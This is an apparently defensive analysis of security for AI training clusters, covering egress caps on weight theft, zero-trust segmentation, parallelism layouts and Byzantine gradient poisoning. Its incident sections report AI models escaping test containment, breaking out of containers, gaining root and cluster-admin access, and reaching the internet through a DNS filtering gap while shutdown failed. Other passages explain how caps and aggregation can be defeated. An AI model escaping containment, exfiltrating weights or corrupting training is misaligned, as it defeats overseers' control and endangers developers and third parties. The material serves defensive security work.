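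Bandwidth figures from Lablup's cluster, which is small by frontier standards, support that warning. Its 60 training nodes each have eight 400-gigabit ports, so together they can send 192 terabits a second into the fabric, 19,200 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit link to the outside.

Faster inspection equipment would solve only part of the problem. Ordinary security software on a node doesn't detect RDMA transfers because they bypass the operating system. The transferred data is also hard to check, since an inspector might have to repeat the calculation that produced a gradient to know whether it was right.

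For connections that carry large flows, Guo and colleagues suggest copying the traffic and inspecting the copy, so that inspection doesn't delay the original. On the fabric, though, the inspection equipment would still have to process the same enormous volume. It would also find an attack only after the data had arrived.

The draft also considers speed in its treatment of encryption. Its discussion of control SC-8, which covers the protection of data in transit, accepts that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" and offers private networks with no route to the outside as a substitute. The guidance on cryptography similarly makes no change for external connections but acknowledges that encryption may not be feasible for internal ones.

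A private network is only a partial substitute. It makes traffic hard for outsiders to read or alter, but doesn't protect against a compromised node already connected to it. The authors also expect that internal encryption may become feasible as hardware and software improve. Some of that hardware now exists, including the network cards and racks described earlier, so an operator buying a new cluster has less reason to rely on the exception than one running an older machine. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted links between accelerators even inside their most restricted enclaves.

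Operators can also restrict traffic without inspecting its contents, as InfiniBand's partition keys do. The lack of inspection points is a good reason not to put a conventional firewall in the middle of the fabric, but a much weaker reason to let every node reach every other node. If anything, an attacker may be able to stay longer where defenders can see very little.

FAI treats the missing inspection and enforcement points as a gap for the industry to fill with new mechanisms. It doesn't conclude that operators should trust the inside of the cluster. In the meantime, it recommends protecting the management plane as one of a company's most sensitive networks.

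### Limiting how fast data can leave

Whether a boundary is strong enough depends on the attacker. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its protections for model weights as a defence against most non-state attackers, but not against nation states with novel attack methods or against sophisticated insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which presumably includes some administrators of a training cluster. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier AI developer could yet stop such attackers.

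Even if an attacker gets inside the boundary, it might still stop them from getting the weights out if it has an egress rate limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. Model weights are very large, and most of what a cluster needs to send out is small, so a cap can make theft very slow while allowing ordinary traffic.

For a model with N parameters, b bytes per parameter and an outbound rate of R bits a second, the time needed to send out a full copy is

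t = 8 × N × b / R

The 8 converts bytes to bits. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table also shows the time for a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter.

| Total outbound rate | Full copy, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
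| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |

A thief copying at 400 gigabits a second, the speed of a single port on the fabric, would finish before anyone could respond. Limiting the rate to 1 megabit a second would give defenders about six months to notice the theft. To make a full copy take at least a year, a company would need a cap of about half a megabit a second.

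Thiergart and colleagues require this cap in control SC-7(10) of their draft standard. They want hardware to enforce it, so that an attacker who controls the software inside the enclave can't raise the limit. They leave each organisation to set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They also want monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden messages, but the cap is supposed to hold even if the monitoring fails.

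This is probably the best evidence for concentrating on the boundary, since one device at each exit can limit theft from thousands of nodes. But the cap doesn't depend on trusting those nodes. It is most valuable after a breach, so people who assume breach also have reason to want it.

### What weakens the limit

Compression is the simplest way to shorten the theft. Reducing each parameter from sixteen bits to four cuts the time at 1 megabit a second from 185 days to 46. The compressed model may be somewhat worse, but it could still be well worth stealing. An attacker with enough control over the accelerators might also train a smaller model to imitate the large one. A model with 100 billion parameters at four bits each would take less than five days to send out, but training it would require a lot of computing, which might attract attention.

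The caps on separate exits also add up. Ten exits limited to 1 megabit a second each can together carry as much as one limited to 10 megabits, so a full copy would take 18.5 days and a compressed one 4.6. If an administrator forgot about a 1-gigabit maintenance link and left it uncapped, a thief could send the compressed copy through it in a little over an hour, however strict the limits elsewhere. The calculation therefore holds only if the company has found every exit.

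The cap must be high enough to carry legitimate traffic. Suppose the enclave also serves the model and runs 10,000 conversations at once. If each produces 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes per token, the total output is 32 megabits a second. With the cap at that level, a thief who displaced all the legitimate traffic could take a full copy of the model in just under six days. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need 58 days but would be harder to notice.

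Thiergart and colleagues state this limitation openly. SC-7(10) assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and where that is untrue, they require other controls. They also suggest ways to reduce the outputs:

- moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave
- removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers
- combining experimental results before sending them out
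- sending out only the plan for an experiment, so that a less capable model outside the enclave can carry it out

The owner sometimes needs to move the weights, for example to another data centre, and at 1 megabit a second that would also take 185 days. The draft standard proposes carrying large transfers on encrypted physical media. This avoids the delay but creates another exit, whose safety depends on guards, procedures and encryption keys. It could also make training one model across distant sites impractical, which the draft lists as an open question.

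Finally, a cap offers little protection for anything small. At 1 megabit a second, ten megabytes of source code would take 80 seconds to leave, and an encryption key would take far less. The company's research ideas may be worth nearly as much to a competitor as the weights, and a description of the important ones could fit in a few pages.

### Why the same cap would not work on the fabric

A slow link at the boundary can stop theft, but operators don't put slow links between the nodes, because training regularly moves as much data between nodes as a thief would want to take.

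Suppose that a run divides the trillion-parameter model evenly among 64 accelerators, with other groups of 64 working on different slices of the data. Each accelerator has about 31 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes per gradient. In a common form of all-reduce, it sends nearly twice that, or about 62 gigabytes, to its counterparts in the other groups on every step. This takes roughly 1.25 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, each step's transfer would take almost six days, and a run may need many thousands of steps.

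Any cap on traffic loose enough for training would also let a compromised node copy its neighbours' weights in seconds or minutes. A monitor that counted bytes would have trouble noticing the theft, since it would add about as much traffic as a step or two of ordinary training. A defender inside the cluster therefore has to control which node may read which memory.

Operators could still limit some other connections. A node's management link mostly carries commands and logs, so a cap there would interfere less with training. The storage network is harder to cap, because checkpoints contain the whole model and operators want to save them quickly.

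### What Anthropic has published about its own limits

Anthropic's egress controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments where the weights are stored. If the system detects unusual bandwidth use, security staff or automated systems can block the traffic. Anthropic announced these controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new security controls. It called the egress controls "preliminary" and described them as more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow established practice.

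Anthropic expected to reach a point "over time" where even an attacker who had compromised much of its infrastructure would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. It did not say that the limits were already low enough to prevent theft. Its aim is less demanding than that of Thiergart and colleagues, whose cap should make theft take too long whether or not anyone notices. Anthropic's approach works only if defenders detect the transfer before it finishes.

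The February 2026 risk report is similarly cautious. Anthropic wrote that its egress limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It listed nine other controls, including requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and segmenting the network to slow an attacker who has broken into a less sensitive system. Anthropic has described the purpose of the egress limits in some detail but has not given the rate, so an outsider can't place them in the table above.

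The egress limits were still on the list in August. However, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the egress limits may or may not be among them. Anthropic has good reasons not to tell attackers where the exceptions are, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how complete the boundary is.

Anthropic has presented egress limits as a step towards keeping the weights on isolated networks, and its view of how soon that could happen has changed. In May 2026, according to the update log in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had given less attention to the physical security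 that a real version would need, but it planned to move some systems for running models into isolated environments in the near future.

The roadmap also gives a reason not to spend too much of a security budget on any one barrier. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, which means getting "a large number of small things right". In October, it added goals for securing its data centres physically and for securing the platforms that run on them, because it is building more data centres and running more of its software directly on the hardware.

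## The argument from assumed breach

A company that keeps discovering exits it didn't know about has some reason to doubt that its boundary will hold for a whole training run. The case for per-node verification starts from that doubt:

1. Boundaries fail.
2. In a cluster of thousands of nodes, an attacker will probably gain control of at least one.
3. If the nodes trust one another, the attacker can move freely from that one to the rest.
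4. Checks on each node limit that movement.
5. A large cluster therefore needs those checks.

The second premise doesn't depend entirely on the first, since a network card with altered firmware is inside the boundary as soon as a technician installs it. The conclusion also requires that the checks limit an attacker's movement enough to be worthwhile. Assuming breach is a design rule that a company can follow without believing that an attacker is inside today.

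### The general case from NSA and CISA

Much of the official support comes from two US agencies, writing about networks in general. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) is mainly for national security systems, the Defense Department and its contractors. It recommends mapping how data flows through a network and dividing the network into segments with strong access controls. This is meant to inhibit lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one machine to reach others, and confine an intrusion to a small part of the network. MeriTalk's *NSA Releases New Zero Trust Guidance* quotes Rob Joyce, then the agency's cybersecurity director, who wanted organisations to assume that "threats exist within the boundaries of their systems".

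The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian agencies, calls the traditional focus on the perimeter "no longer effective" in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) and tells designers to presume that their networks are already compromised. It gives the example of a data centre with all its servers in one segment, where any compromised machine in the organisation may be able to reach every server. Microsegmentation divides the network into much smaller segments, so that a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its work. CISA expects this to help contain malware, misconfigured systems and insiders, and presents it as an addition to other defences.

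CISA's examples are office networks of user devices, web servers and databases. A web server may need to reach only one database among hundreds of machines, so the rule cuts off nearly everything else. A training node needs far more connections. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 nodes of eight accelerators each, and a run divides the model among groups of 64 accelerators, or eight nodes, making 250 groups. Each node exchanges data with the seven others in its group and may also exchange gradients with its counterpart in each of the other 249 groups. In that case, it needs to reach 256 of the other 1,999 nodes, or about 13 per cent.

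Blocking the remaining 87 per cent would be a real restriction. But an attacker who took over one of those 256 neighbours could then reach that node's neighbours, so every node in the cluster would be within two steps. Even under confinement, a compromised node would still receive whatever the training algorithm sends it.

A training cluster is easier to segment than an office network in one respect. CISA's process includes finding out which systems depend on which, and this can be slow in an old office network. A cluster's scheduler already has a list of the nodes in each job.

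CISA also advises organisations to consider how an attacker could bypass each kind of segmentation. Rules in the switch or in a separately managed network card would be harder to bypass than a firewall on the training node.

### The chance of at least one compromised node

The second premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. If each of n nodes independently has a chance p of falling to an attacker during a run, the chance that at least one falls is

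P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 2,000 nodes independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. On average, two nodes would be compromised.

The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Nodes | Each node's chance: 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
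| 500 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Someone who favours the enclave can therefore accept the formula and reject the conclusion, because a larger cluster makes a compromise more likely but not inevitable. If a strong boundary and careful purchasing brought each node's chance of compromise down to 0.001 per cent, a run on 2,000 nodes would have a 2 per cent chance of including a compromised one. But over ten such runs, if each run's chance were independent, the chance that at least one included a compromised node would be about 18 per cent.

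### Why nodes do not fail independently

The formula also assumes that nodes are compromised independently. But operators usually install the same software image, including the operating system and drivers, on every node because identical machines are easier to run and repair. The nodes also tend to have the same models of network card and accelerator. An attacker who finds a flaw in one node may be able to exploit it on all of them.

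Suppose each node still has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, but all of that risk comes from one shared flaw. The chance that at least one node is compromised is then 0.1 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if the risks were independent. But if one node is compromised, all 2,000 are, so the average number of compromised nodes is still two.

A mixture of independent and shared failures is more realistic. If each node has a 0.05 per cent chance of being compromised independently, and there is also a 0.05 per cent chance that a shared flaw opens every node, an attacker gets at least one node in about 63 per cent of runs and the whole cluster in about one run in 2,000. Under full independence, the chance of losing all the nodes would be 0.001²⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The 86 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often an attacker gets a node, and its assumption of independence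 obscures the risk of losing them all.

Shared flaws also weaken the fourth premise. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of three checks has a 0.1 per cent chance of defeating all three if the checks are independent. If the checks run the same software and one flaw defeats them all, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and even two thousand copies of the same check can be little better than one.

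Admission checks don't catch an unknown flaw in the approved image. Every node that runs the image will produce the correct boot measurements and pass, even though they are all vulnerable in the same way. Rules in a switch run on different software, so a flaw in the nodes' image doesn't also compromise the switch, though the switches may share a flaw of their own.

People and programs can share credentials as well as software. OpenAI described an example in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Before the intrusion, many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one credential for an internal service. In June, AI agents in an evaluation used that credential and a flaw in the service to gain administrator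 access.

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust. This design is more demanding than installing the same check on every node.

### Stolen logins at European supercomputers

In May 2020, operators of supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed their systems to users after discovering intruders. One was ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, in Edinburgh. The security team at EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers were moving from one site to another with stolen credentials for SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine. In one campaign EGI described, the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Security researchers examining malware from the affected sites found a program that could give an intruder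 root access. Those reports didn't identify the attackers.

The boundary failed first because it couldn't distinguish a stolen login from a legitimate one. The interior also failed wherever an intruder with an ordinary user's account gained administrator privileges.

Multi-factor authentication at the login machines, a boundary measure, would probably have helped most. Admission checks would have helped little, since the intruders could use machines that had started normally with approved software. Confinement could have limited what the intruders could reach with a stolen account, including through onward connections to other sites. Encrypting traffic between nodes would not have stopped someone with a valid login.

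Large numbers of academics from many institutions use supercomputers of this kind, so thieves have far more logins to steal than they would on a company's training cluster. The case is still a warning about how far a thief can get with one login. Under the relaxed login rules in NIST's draft overlay, a thief who got past the entry check could also move from node to node without repeating it.

### The ByteDance intern

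ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training jobs in a research project. It denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial projects were unharmed. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

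The dismissal and the company's accusation are well established, but the method is not. The anonymous posts that described altered training code and model files with hidden malicious instructions are weak evidence for what happened.

If ByteDance's account is right, the failure happened inside the cluster. The intern had legitimate access, so there was no boundary to break through, and an egress limit would not have helped either.

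Per-node checks might not have done much better. Measured boot stops before the training job starts, so it would miss changes to code or model files that the job loads later. Encrypted links would have delivered the spoiled results unchanged. A TEE would have run altered code too, unless the attestation covered the training code and someone had approved the right version.

Of the four grades, confinement comes closest to what would have helped, which was preventing one employee's account from changing files that other people's jobs load or interfering with those jobs directly. NIST's zero trust tenets call for such narrow access, but much of it concerns storage permissions and code review. The incident is therefore good evidence against trusting everyone inside, but weaker evidence for verifying every server.

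### The model that reached the internet

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped a training environment meant to restrict its access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) recounts the incident from the company's report. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

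Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It planned to resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, and to retrain the model involved from scratch.

Both the boundary and the response failed in this case. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model took over other nodes. Admission checks, encrypted traffic and distrust of the host would not have helped, because the model was running on approved machines and sending its own messages. Confinement could have added a second filter in the network card or the switch port, but that filter would have needed different rules from the first. If both filters had the same gap in their handling of DNS traffic, the model could have passed through both.

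An egress cap could have protected the weights while the shutdown was failing. At 1 megabit a second, about 1.2 gigabytes could have left in two and three-quarter hours, or roughly 0.06 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. The cap would not have stopped the model from asking a chatbot a question, because that takes very little data.

Much of OpenAI's later work went into the boundary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, begins with containing models in sandboxed environments during research. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article about those measures from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now runs without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

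That should prevent another delay of two and a half hours if the new mechanism works. It is still slow compared with the fabric, where a single port could carry most of a 2-terabyte model in 35 seconds.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its new containment by attacking it. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that separates a program from the server running it. Escapes from virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks are both failures of internal defences. These results probably support assuming breach better than the September incident does, because OpenAI had just rebuilt its defences with great care.

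OpenAI also wants a check on the run as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Developers could use this documentation to question an assumption that all the nodes share, which an identical check on every node would miss.

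### Hostile neighbours in a single-tenant cluster

Supporters of the enclave can reply that a cluster with one owner has no rival customers and so no hostile neighbours.

A neighbouring machine becomes hostile when an attacker controls it, whoever pays for it. The July intrusion is the clearest example, because all the workloads in the test environment belonged to OpenAI and the attackers were among them. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents got out of a container, the software wrapping meant to isolate them, and gained root access on the worker node underneath. They then moved laterally through the connected environment. In a separate run the same day, agents gained administrator control of a whole cluster in OpenAI's cloud, and the company had to rebuild the cluster.

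The events at Hugging Face also test the claims that attackers move freely and that checks slow them down. One agent obtained a worker node's temporary credentials and could read information about that node, but the credentials were narrow and the system refused its requests for wider access. Other agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents needed a flaw or a credential to make progress, so "freely" is a little strong, but they moved faster than many security teams would respond.

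The analogy with a training cluster has limits. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The reported attacks went through shared services and cloud systems, not the network fabric that carries gradients. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, it doesn't choose actions or run programs, and the nodes run the company's code. If a cluster did only pretraining, the claim that it has no hostile neighbours would be much more plausible.

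Reinforcement learning is different because the model may write and run code during training, and nobody at the company has reviewed that code. An operator could separate the machines that run it from the nodes that hold the weights and calculate the gradients, and keep more trust among those nodes. That would address attacks by the model, but not a stolen login, a dishonest employee or an altered network card.

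OpenAI no longer assumes that everything inside its research clusters can be trusted. According to the technical report, its new cluster architecture allows for the possibility that any workload, service or compute node is compromised. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. Workloads should not be able to change their own network boundaries. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when unused. The stated aim is that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network.

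This is a form of confinement, and it follows the assume-breach argument closely. But OpenAI has applied the strictest rules to particular kinds of work, including jobs that involve its most capable models, and it has said little publicly about barriers between nodes that are exchanging gradients in the same run. The company is also planning for its internal checks to fail as well as its boundary, since it wants few, if any, paths out of a cluster even if an attacker takes over the whole cluster.

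## What one compromised node can take or spoil

Nodes working on the same run have to accept data from one another, however carefully the operator has checked them. An intruder who takes over a node after it has passed every check can do whatever training requires a node to do, including reading the weights that pass through it and contributing numbers to the shared result.

### Which weights pass through a node

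The share of the model that a node can access depends on how engineers divide the work. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, or 2 terabytes of weights, and be trained on nodes like Lablup's, which have eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

In plain data parallelism, every accelerator holds the whole model, so an intruder on any node can copy all of it. The model must therefore fit in each device's memory, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. A 2-terabyte model is more than ten times too big, so companies combine data parallelism with methods that split the model.

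*MOLT* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning, explains that fully sharded data parallelism gives each accelerator a slice of every parameter tensor. With 1,024 accelerators, each holds about 2 gigabytes, so a node stores only about 16 gigabytes of the model.

Storing only a slice of each layer on an accelerator protects the model less than it appears to, because the accelerator needs the whole layer to do its calculations. According to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), the accelerator gathers the missing slices from its peers before working on a layer and frees the memory afterwards. It does this for every layer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, for each microbatch (a portion of the step's data). So all 2 terabytes pass through every node in a single step, and receiving them over eight 400-gigabit ports takes at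 least five seconds.

The training software keeps only a few layers in accelerator memory at once, but an intruder could copy each layer elsewhere before the software discards it. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, describes nodes with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory each. Training uses some of that, but a copy of the model compressed to half a terabyte might well fit in the rest.

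Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among a group of accelerators. The accelerators exchange activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, rather than weights. These exchanges happen in every layer, and Fan and colleagues note that they are fast only over short-range links such as NVLink. With eight-accelerator nodes, engineers therefore tend to keep the group inside one node, so an intruder who controls that node has all the pieces. In the newer racks, a group of 64 accelerators can span 16 trays of four, so each tray holds a sixteenth of the model, or 125 gigabytes.

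Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages and assigns each stage to different accelerators. Neighbouring stages exchange activations and their gradients, but not weights. With 16 equal stages, a node in one stage can access at most about 125 gigabytes of weights, and less if several nodes share the stage.

| Method | Weights a node stores | What other nodes send it | Weights it sees in one step |
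|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism alone | 2 TB, if they fit | Gradients | 2 TB |
| Full sharding over 1,024 accelerators | About 16 GB | Slices of every layer, and gradients | 2 TB |
| Tensor parallelism over 16 trays | 125 GB | Activations and their gradients | 125 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism with 16 stages | At most 125 GB | Activations and their gradients | At most 125 GB |

An intruder needs at least one node in each of the pipeline's 16 stages to assemble the whole model. An intruder who gains nodes at random needs about 54 on average, or 16 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16), while one who can choose the nodes needs only 16. A flaw shared by all the nodes would give access to every stage at once.

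### How real runs mix the methods

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different accelerators and sends each token to the accelerators that hold its experts. The *Kimi K2* report describes 16 pipeline stages combined with 16-way expert parallelism, which spreads one copy of the model over 256 accelerators, or 32 nodes. Each node holds about 65 gigabytes of weights, or 3 per cent of the model, plus some duplicates of layers that every token uses. *Kimi K2.5*, a page of notes on the model's successor, quotes a technical report that describes the same layout.

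Reinforcement learning exposed much more of the model. In each round, the training software has to pass updated weights to the software that generates answers. Kimi's engineers broadcast all the weights across the entire cluster, although each worker needed only some of them. This was simpler and faster than sending each worker only its own part, and an update took less than 30 seconds. A node that had access to 3 per cent of the weights during pretraining could copy all of them during reinforcement learning. During this stage, the model may also be running code that nobody has reviewed.

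Engineers usually choose a layout for speed and memory, but the choice can also change how much of the model one node holds. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 pipeline stages and groups of eight accelerators that divide the experts among themselves. If each group fills one node, a node holds a sixteenth of the model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that accelerators with more memory allowed the engineers to use eight stages for the next model, which reduced idle time. Each node then held an eighth of the model.

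*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an unrelated model, goes further and recommends considering no pipeline when memory is sufficient and the global batch is small. Fan and colleagues found that their method, which gathers weights as full sharding does, ran 27 to 31 per cent faster than a tuned setup with a pipeline on one test model. Each accelerator gathers only the experts assigned to it, so their method doesn't necessarily send all the weights to every node. If 64 accelerators share the experts, a tray of four would gather a sixteenth of the experts' weights. It would also gather all the layers that every token uses, unless tensor parallelism splits those too.

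An operator could also combine a pipeline with full sharding, so that each node gathers only the layers in its own stage. *Piper* (2026), which presents a system for programming such combinations, finds that existing training frameworks only partly support this one.

Some researchers choose the layout specifically to prevent any participant from getting the full model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used pipeline stages to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 volunteered nodes over 40 days, and each participant held only one stage. This is good evidence that training can work without giving anyone the full weights, though a trillion-parameter model would be more than a hundred times larger. The protection also assumes that participants don't pool their stages.

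### Why one false gradient is enough

A node with access to only a small part of the weights may still be able to spoil the whole model. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no linear averaging rule can tolerate even one Byzantine worker, a machine that may behave in any way, including maliciously.

Suppose that n workers submit gradients V₁ to Vₙ, and the system combines them with fixed weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of which is zero:

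F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

In ordinary averaging, every λ is 1/n. Let the attacker control worker n, and let U be the result the attacker wants. Setting F equal to U and solving for Vₙ gives

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Because λₙ isn't zero, this value always exists. If the attacker submits it, the combined gradient is exactly U.

Suppose three honest workers submit gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for a single weight, and an attacker controls a fourth worker. The attacker wants an average of −1, which would move the weight the wrong way. The honest gradients add up to 3, so the attacker submits 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7, and the average becomes (3 − 7)/4 = −1.

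To hit U exactly, the attacker needs to know the λs and the weighted sum of everyone else's gradients. Blanchard and colleagues assume stronger attackers, who know the rule and every gradient that the other workers propose, and can cooperate with one another.

A real intruder may know much less, but can use the honest gradient from the compromised node's own data as an estimate of the others' average. Under ordinary averaging, the intruder will then miss U by slightly less than the estimate's error. An attacker who only wants to ruin the run doesn't need an estimate and can submit enormous numbers.

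Enormous gradients are also easy to notice. With 250 workers and honest gradients of about 1, the attacker would have to submit about −499 to reverse the average. If the system limited every gradient to the range from −1 to 1, the attacker could reduce the average by only 0.8 per cent. The limit has to apply to each worker's gradient before averaging, because limiting the average afterwards, as training software commonly does, would leave the attacker in control of its direction.

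### Partial sums in a ring all-reduce

A ring all-reduce makes each worker's contribution harder to inspect because the accelerators add up their gradients while passing them along. Lee and colleagues explain the process with three accelerators, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each splits its gradient into chunks a, b and c, so a₀ is accelerator 0's version of chunk a.

1. Accelerator 0 sends a₀ to accelerator 1, accelerator 1 sends b₁ to accelerator 2, and accelerator 2 sends c₂ to accelerator 0. Each receiver adds its own version of the chunk.
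2. Each accelerator passes on the sum it has just made, and the next one adds its own version. Accelerator 2 now has a₀ + a₁ + a₂, accelerator 0 has the total for b, and accelerator 1 has the total for c.
3. Each accelerator sends its finished total to the next one in the ring.
4. Each passes on the total it has just received, so all three now have all three totals.

With n accelerators, there are n − 1 rounds of adding and n − 1 rounds of copying.

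Suppose an intruder controls accelerator 1. In the second round, accelerator 1 should send a₀ + a₁ to accelerator 2, but the intruder can make it discard a₀ and send any number instead. Accelerator 2 never receives a₀ separately, so it can't check the sum. During the copying rounds, the intruder can also alter the finished total for b before accelerator 1 passes it on. In a longer ring, every later accelerator would then receive the false total.

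The last accelerator to add to a chunk is in an even stronger position because it receives the sum of all the other contributions, which the attacker in Blanchard's proof needs to know. In a ring of 250, each accelerator is last for one of the 250 chunks and handles partial sums for another 248.

Encrypting traffic between accelerators doesn't stop a compromised node from corrupting the sum. Lee and colleagues describe how each receiver decrypts the chunk, adds its own part, and encrypts the result with a new authentication tag. A valid tag shows which accelerator sent the chunk, but not that it added correctly.

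Fan and colleagues describe two other ways to combine gradients. In the first, NVLink switches do the adding, so accelerators don't handle one another's partial sums. The operator then has to trust the switches' arithmetic, and a compromised accelerator can still submit a false gradient of its own. In the second, each accelerator receives all the separate contributions to one chunk and adds them up locally. This takes more memory but lets the receiver compare the contributions.

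### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one called Krum. For n workers, of which at most f are malicious, Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the gradient with the lowest score. A malicious gradient can be selected only if it is close to many others, which limits the harm it can do.

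Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, and its guarantee holds only if the honest gradients are fairly consistent. With 250 workers and one attacker, the paper's formula requires each worker's gradient noise to be less than about 4.5 per cent of the true gradient's length. This is very hard to achieve because each worker estimates the gradient from different data. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the proof does not apply.

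Krum also wastes computation, because it uses one gradient and throws away the other 249. MultiKrum instead averages several of the best-scoring gradients. Engineers often preferred it even before it was proved robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Comparing every pair of n gradients takes work proportional to n² times the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a faster rule, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. In experiments, the rule defeated many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Researchers are also adapting these rules to newer training methods. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) does this for Muon, which Kimi K2's engineers used in modified form.

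The calculation must also run on a machine that can be trusted. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable central server, but with 250 complete gradients of 2 terabytes each, that server would receive 500 terabytes at every step. Receiving that much would take a single node with eight 400-gigabit ports about 21 minutes. Spreading the work over the cluster would solve the bandwidth problem, but the nodes comparing the gradients could then be compromised too.

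Many large runs have another weak point after the gradients are combined. In the Kimi K2 and A.X runs, nodes divide up the data kept by the optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into weight changes. Each node updates its share of the weights and sends the new values to the others. A compromised node can therefore distribute false weights even if the gradients were correct. Comparing copies of the model afterwards wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because every copy could have received the same false values. Another node could check the update by repeating it. This would take little computing but require a second copy of the optimiser's data.

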